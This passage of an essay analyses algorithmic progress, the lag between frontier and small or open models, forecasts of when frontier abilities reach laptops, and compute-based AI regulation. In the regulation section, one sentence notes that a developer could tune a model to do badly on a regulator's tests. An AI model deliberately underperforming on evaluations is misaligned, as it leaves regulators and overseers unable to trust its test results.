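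The oil result is the hardest to believe. BP's computing grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points for each factor of ten would raise the success rate by 228 points. The regression offsets this with a decline of 14 points a year, or 294 points over 21 years, because the easy wells had gone. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points. Computing and difficulty both rose steadily, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but dropped three because their data were scarce or implausible.

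*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measures how much newer language models speed up consulting, data-analysis and management tasks. It counts any gain that training compute doesn't predict as algorithmic progress, so that category also includes the effect of users' growing experience. The estimated effect of compute is too uncertain (p ≈ 0.31) to support any particular split between compute and algorithmic progress.

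### Counting steps instead of points

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied problems with exact answers, such as finding the shortest route through a network. They counted the steps that an algorithm needs in the worst case for an input of size *n*, without using ratings or regressions. From 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers they assembled 113 *algorithm families*, each containing the successive methods for one problem. They could calculate yearly rates of improvement for 110 families, which they compared with a standard measure of processor speed.

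| Size of the input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at about a trillion items.

The *maximum subarray* problem shows why input size matters so much. The task is to find the unbroken run with the largest sum in a list of *n* positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with the obvious solution, which adds up every possible run and takes about *n*³ steps. By 1982 Kadane had a method that takes about *n* steps. It goes through the list once and, at each number, finds the largest sum of any run ending there. This is the larger of the number alone and the number plus the previous sum. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, these sums are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 9, so the answer is 9, from the run 4, −1, 6.

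On a machine that does a billion steps a second, the old method handles ten numbers in a millionth of a second, so nobody would notice the improvement. For a million numbers, the old method takes about 32 years and the new one takes a thousandth of a second.

From 1977 to 2021, the improvement averaged 37% a year for a thousand numbers and 87% a year for a million. These averages are slightly artificial, since all of the gain came in the first five years, whereas hardware improved much more smoothly. No further gain of this kind is possible, because any method has to read every number at least once.

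Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, so a method that needs *n* steps and one that needs 50*n* look the same. Sherry and Thompson worked out the constants for 65% of the families and found that including them hardly changed the size of the improvements. The main exception is fast matrix multiplication, where some methods that need fewer steps by this count have such large constants that nobody uses them.

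The study excludes methods that accept a small error, which rules out neural networks. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) covers some of these methods for 118 problems, nearly the same set. Approximation had brought a substantial gain for only about a fifth of them, but the gain can be very large. Finding the exact shortest tour of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, and the general problem becomes exponentially harder as stops are added. A tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest can be found in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the number of stops.

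Only around 10% of the problems changed category when Li and colleagues varied the input size or the permitted error. This doesn't contradict Sherry and Thompson, because the two studies compare different things. Sherry and Thompson compared the latest exact method with the first one, while Li and colleagues compared the best approximate method with the best exact one. The second comparison mostly shows either no gain or one so large that it stays in the top category at any input size.

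Li and colleagues also suggest that neural networks will often lack guarantees of accuracy, since so few of the classical problems have approximate methods with guarantees. This is a fair warning about reliability, but it has little bearing on cost, because a classifier can get 93% of a test right without a guarantee for its worst case.

Algorithms for these classical problems have improved less in memory use, often the tighter limit on a phone, than in speed. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Rome and others that found minimal improvement in memory use for 80% of the problems and in running time for around half.

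### Which differences are real

Several of these studies include chess, which shows how much the method can change the answer. Measured in Elo points, the share of improvement due to computing is 88% in the regression, while the share due to hardware is about half in Grace's subtraction and 23% in Hippke's match between Rebel and Stockfish. Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different periods. The methods also differ in how they treat gains made while hardware and software improved together, which the regression attributes to computing and subtraction attributes to software.

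The gap between chess at 88% and Go at 49% also comes mostly from the method. A tenfold increase in computing is associated with almost the same gain in both games. Multiplying that gain by the yearly growth in computing accounts for 34 of the 38 points a year that chess programs gained (90%) and 71 of the 84 that Go programs gained (85%). Go's 49% is lower because individual Go programs lie further from the fitted line. Some of that scatter is real, since a new search method lifted Go programs sharply after 2006. Thompson and colleagues also had to infer Go ratings from opponents' ranks and handicaps, which are rough measures. The 94% for temperature, by contrast, comes from a single agency whose forecasts and computers both improved steadily.

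Sherry and Thompson measured every family by counting steps, so the spread among their families is much better evidence of a real difference. Nearly half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because somebody replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially. Some of the limits on improvement are mathematical, since a separate analysis that Li and colleagues cite found that around half of the problems already have a method whose growth in steps nobody can improve on.

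Measured progress also depends on the size of the problem, which each analyst chooses. Someone who sorts a thousand names and someone who searches a billion web pages would correctly give different answers about how much the same algorithms had improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the same dependence for language models, with compute in place of problem size, and Erdil and Besiroglu found that measured progress varies with the difficulty of an image test.

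Grace's logic problems fit this pattern. Those that first took under a second were solved 9% faster each year, and those that first took over 100 seconds were solved 24% faster. Chance probably exaggerates the gap, because a problem that took unusually long by chance in one contest will tend to take less time in the next.

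## Who gains when costs fall, and what can be forecast

An improvement that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets the largest companies build a better one. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the *access effect*, in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls and more people can afford it, from the *performance effect*, in which each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget.

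### One large budget and one small one

Suppose a company spends $100 million training each new model and a university group spends $1 million. Suppose also that spending ten times as much adds 10 points to a model's score, and that better chips and methods together cut the cost of reaching a given score to a tenth every two years.

| Year | Company's score | University's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
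| 2 | 90 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 |
| 6 | 110 | 90 |

The university reaches the company's original score of 80 in year 4. By then the company has reached 100, so it is still 20 points ahead. The length of the lag depends on the two budgets and the pace of improvement:

lag in years = log(large budget ÷ small budget) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

In this case, the formula gives log 100 ÷ log 3.16, or four years. It works no matter how steeply scores rise with spending, as long as more spending always gives a higher score and both developers get the same gain per dollar.

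In practice, the largest developers also raise their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that these developers doubled their spending on training compute about every two years. If the company did this and the university did not, the company would spend $400 million in year 4 and score 106. The university would need another 5.2 years to match that score.

The formula overestimates the lag for today's language models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, a tenfold difference in budget should mean a lag of about 19 months. Yet the best open-weight models, some of them from these two companies, were only four months behind the best proprietary ones, according to a May 2026 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*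 page.

This may be partly because efficiency improves faster than threefold a year. Smaller developers also copy published methods, hire researchers from the leaders and train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that training on those outputs alone can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### When the leader loses its lead

Now suppose the test in the example has a maximum score of 100 points. The company reaches it in year 4 and the university in year 8. The lag is still four years, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to zero.

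Pilz and colleagues give an example of a performance ceiling: programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a voice-control program needs to understand only a fixed set of commands and gains nothing from recognising rarer words.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that language models in general will converge. In the paper's model, even a company that increases its compute exponentially faster than its rivals eventually has little advantage. The loss curves described earlier show why this could happen. Avoidable loss can't fall below zero, so the leader's advantage can never exceed the follower's avoidable loss, which shrinks as the follower's compute grows. With the Transformer's measured exponent of 0.093, a leader with 100 times the compute has 65% of the follower's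 avoidable loss. If the follower's avoidable loss is 2.0, the gap is 0.70, and it falls to 0.45 once both have 100 times as much compute.

It is less clear whether a smaller gap in loss means a smaller gap in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up, points out that accuracy on a test has an upper limit, so a gap in accuracy has to close eventually. Other measures have no upper limit, including the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person.

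Suppose one model makes a fatal mistake in 1 of every 500 steps and another in 1 of every 1,000. The first has an even chance of finishing a 346-step task, and the second a 693-step task. If both become ten times as reliable, the gap between their error rates shrinks from 0.1 percentage points to 0.01, but the tasks they can finish half the time lengthen to about 3,470 and 6,930 steps, so the gap in task length grows tenfold. Customers who ask single questions would hardly notice which model answered, but those with long jobs would still pay for the better one.

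However, a lead won't necessarily keep growing just because the scale has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that using more compute while a model works on a task has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's measure too.

A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe winner-take-all effects, which can arise when a company builds its model into a search engine or office software that people already use. In zero-sum competition, a tiny advantage is enough to win. For example, a trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit.

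Secrecy also helps leaders. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Efficiency gains that a company keeps secret lower its own costs but have no access effect for anyone else.

When advanced abilities spread to small models, some people outside the industry also gain and others lose. Thompson's slides, also titled *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, contrast two outcomes. If only big models have advanced abilities, a few companies or countries dominate. If small models have them too, both developing countries and cybercriminals get better tools.

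### Why cheaper AI can mean more spending

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and many commentators concluded that demand for AI chips would fall. Epoch AI argues in a 2025 essay that spending is more likely to rise.

Total spending on AI can fall or rise when prices drop. If the price of a task falls to a tenth, spending halves if customers buy five times as many tasks and doubles if they buy 20 times as many. According to the essay, the result depends on how readily buyers replace other things, especially human labour, with AI. The essay rejects the popular comparison with the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a fuel more efficiently increases total consumption, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces consumption.

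The essay gives two reasons to expect a rise. The performance effect makes large training runs more rewarding, and cheaper, better services can replace more human work. Distillation mostly widens access to an existing level of performance, whereas DeepSeek's changes to its model's design should also improve the largest models.

Spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms were improving, so greater efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. But efficiency didn't necessarily cause the increase, because investors' hopes for the technology could have driven both research and spending.

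The history of ordinary computers supports either forecast, depending on the period. The cost of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. As a share of GDP, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, then declined. According to the essay, AI will probably follow the same course if it stalls at chatbots. If AI could do all human work, spending on compute might instead approach the 60% of American GDP that now goes to workers, about 100 times the share spent on computing hardware.

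Such a rebound can hurt home users even as models become more efficient, because data centres' demand for chips has already made memory more expensive.

### What a constant lag predicts

The simplest way to forecast when a skill will reach a cheap device is to add the usual lag to the date when frontier systems acquired it. This requires no theory of what makes AI cheaper, but it works only if the lag stays the same.

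A constant lag also doesn't mean small models are catching up. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model that is always seven months behind stays about 8 points behind (14 × 7/12).

Open models will catch up with proprietary ones only if their lag shrinks. Epoch AI's estimates give little support for a steady decline, putting the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* uses the lag to predict the date in its title. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that American companies with proprietary models will pull clearly ahead.

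The lag on home hardware has varied a good deal. For each of four dates, the table shows the best model then listed in the published index data that would fit on one gaming card at 4 bits per parameter.

| Model on one card | Released | Score | Frontier score at the time | Gap | Time since the frontier reached the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | 130.0 | 7.6 | 15 months |
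| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | 136.6 | 5.6 | 3 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | 147.5 | 10.7 | 8 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | 158.6 | 13.5 | 12 months |

Tiny differences in score account for some of this variation. OpenAI's o1-mini scored only 0.2 points less than gpt-oss-20b, and treating the two as equal would lengthen gpt-oss-20b's lag from 8 months to 11. The data also leave out some strong small models, including EXAONE 4.0, so the true lags may be shorter. Still, a forecast based on Phi-4's three-month lag would have been badly wrong about the next two models.

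The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares 17 tests and finds that open models of any size are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

### A forecast for 2029

*Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (Saagar Pateder, June 2026) forecasts that a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 will run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory by early 2029. Fable 5 came out the same month, so the implied lag is about 32 months.

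That is cautious compared with the record so far. In the table above, the best model that runs on one card improved by about 12.5 points a year. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on the same index, 17.5 points more than Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. At that pace, a 32 GB gaming card would run a model as good as Fable 5 around September 2027. A 16 GB laptop needs a smaller model. K2 Horizon 7B took about seven months to overtake a model with more than four times as many parameters, and with a similar delay, the laptop would run a model at Fable 5's level in spring 2028.

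Pateder's date therefore leaves most of a year to spare. But if small models improved at half the recent pace, even the gaming card would not reach Fable 5's level until early 2029, and the laptop would miss the date.

His forecast covers test scores only. He expects equal performance in real work to take another 6 to 12 months, which would mean late 2029 or early 2030. The forecast also depends on several assumptions about developers, models and hardware.

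**Developers keep releasing weights.** Laptop owners can only run models whose weights they can download. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay describes companies moving both towards and away from open releases. Alibaba had shown signs of favouring closed releases, and Meta had backed away from its earlier support for open models, while Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success. If all the leading developers stopped releasing weights, prices for rented models could keep falling while home users waited indefinitely. But one capable developer that keeps releasing them may be enough, as Facebook was in Go.

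**Small models can use some of the improvements found in large ones.** A laptop limits a model's size but not the compute used to train it, so a scale-dependent improvement can reach a laptop if it needs a lot of training compute but not a large model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which reinforcement learning on small models levelled off far below the results for larger ones, but also evidence that filtering training text helps most when compute is limited. Factual knowledge is the clearest obstacle, since small models have barely improved at storing it.

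**The work doesn't need much more inference.** Qwen3.8 27B wrote about 110,000 tokens per task on a recent set of tests. A laptop that writes 20 tokens a second would need about an hour and a half for each task. If a small model matched Fable 5's score by writing ten times as many tokens, the forecast would technically be correct, but each task would take about 15 hours on that laptop.

**Laptops with 16 GB remain affordable.** High memory prices are the least serious threat to the forecast, because Pateder assumes no improvement in laptops and 16 GB machines already exist. Continued shortages would affect how many people own one, and the cheapest suitable machine could cost more than his estimate of about $1,000.

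Fable 5's level is fixed, so faster progress at the frontier would not make the forecast wrong. But if the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, it would be about 37 points above Fable 5 by early 2029. The laptop's owner would then have the performance of 2026's best model but be much further behind the frontier than one-card users were in 2026.

### Rules based on compute

Some governments use compute to decide which AI models or chips to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for models that may pose a "systemic risk". By the standard estimate, a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens of training text to reach that threshold. This estimate excludes the compute used for any larger model whose answers helped to train the smaller one.

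In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that such rules leave a serious gap. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, examined over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of online fraud and disinformation, and found that consumer hardware would be enough for nearly all of them.

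Puri found that lowering the thresholds would affect ordinary work first, because each of the legitimate uses he measured, including speech transcription, spam detection and protein structure prediction, needed more computing than any of the harmful ones. He recommends testing models directly for dangerous abilities, using AI for defence, and making institutions harder to deceive. These measures also have weaknesses. For instance, a developer could tune a model to do badly on a regulator's tests.

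Puri's estimates show only that small models are cheap to run. He accepts that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to cause the harm. Compute rules still limit activities that become more dangerous with scale, such as mass surveillance.

Forethought thinks a cap on training compute might hold for longer than its supporters assume. It discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁵ operations would fit under the cap after 2.1 years. But many past algorithmic improvements gave larger gains at larger amounts of compute. Forethought estimates that when compute is held at 10¹⁸ operations, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability about every 13 months.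 At that slower rate, the ability would fit under the cap after 3.6 years.

That figure may underestimate or overestimate the rate of progress. It is based on loss, so it leaves out distillation and much of the gain from reinforcement learning. However, nearly all of the progress it measures came from the switch to Transformers, which developers can't repeat.

Pilz and colleagues argue that rules for large training runs give society time to prepare for a dangerous ability, even though the rules can't stop it from spreading. The largest developers will probably be the first to build a model with such an ability. If governments require them to test for dangerous abilities and share the results, everyone else gets a warning of what cheaper models will be able to do later. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before the ability reaches malicious users the "critical period". Governments could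 use this time to strengthen defences or to control physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment. The largest developers could also use their better models, or many more copies of them, to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The warning fails if a developer doesn't notice the ability before release, and publishing the weights ends the critical period at once. In fields where attack is much easier than defence, even a long warning may not be enough.

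How long defenders have before an attacker can run a model with frontier abilities depends on the attacker's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the largest open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier on general tests and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Models that run on a single gaming card were about a year behind in April 2026. An attacker with an ordinary laptop may have to wait until 2029 for the abilities of Fable 5.

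Defenders sometimes fail to act in time even when they have a short warning. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could exploit flaws in Firefox after the browser's developers had published the fixes but before users had received them.
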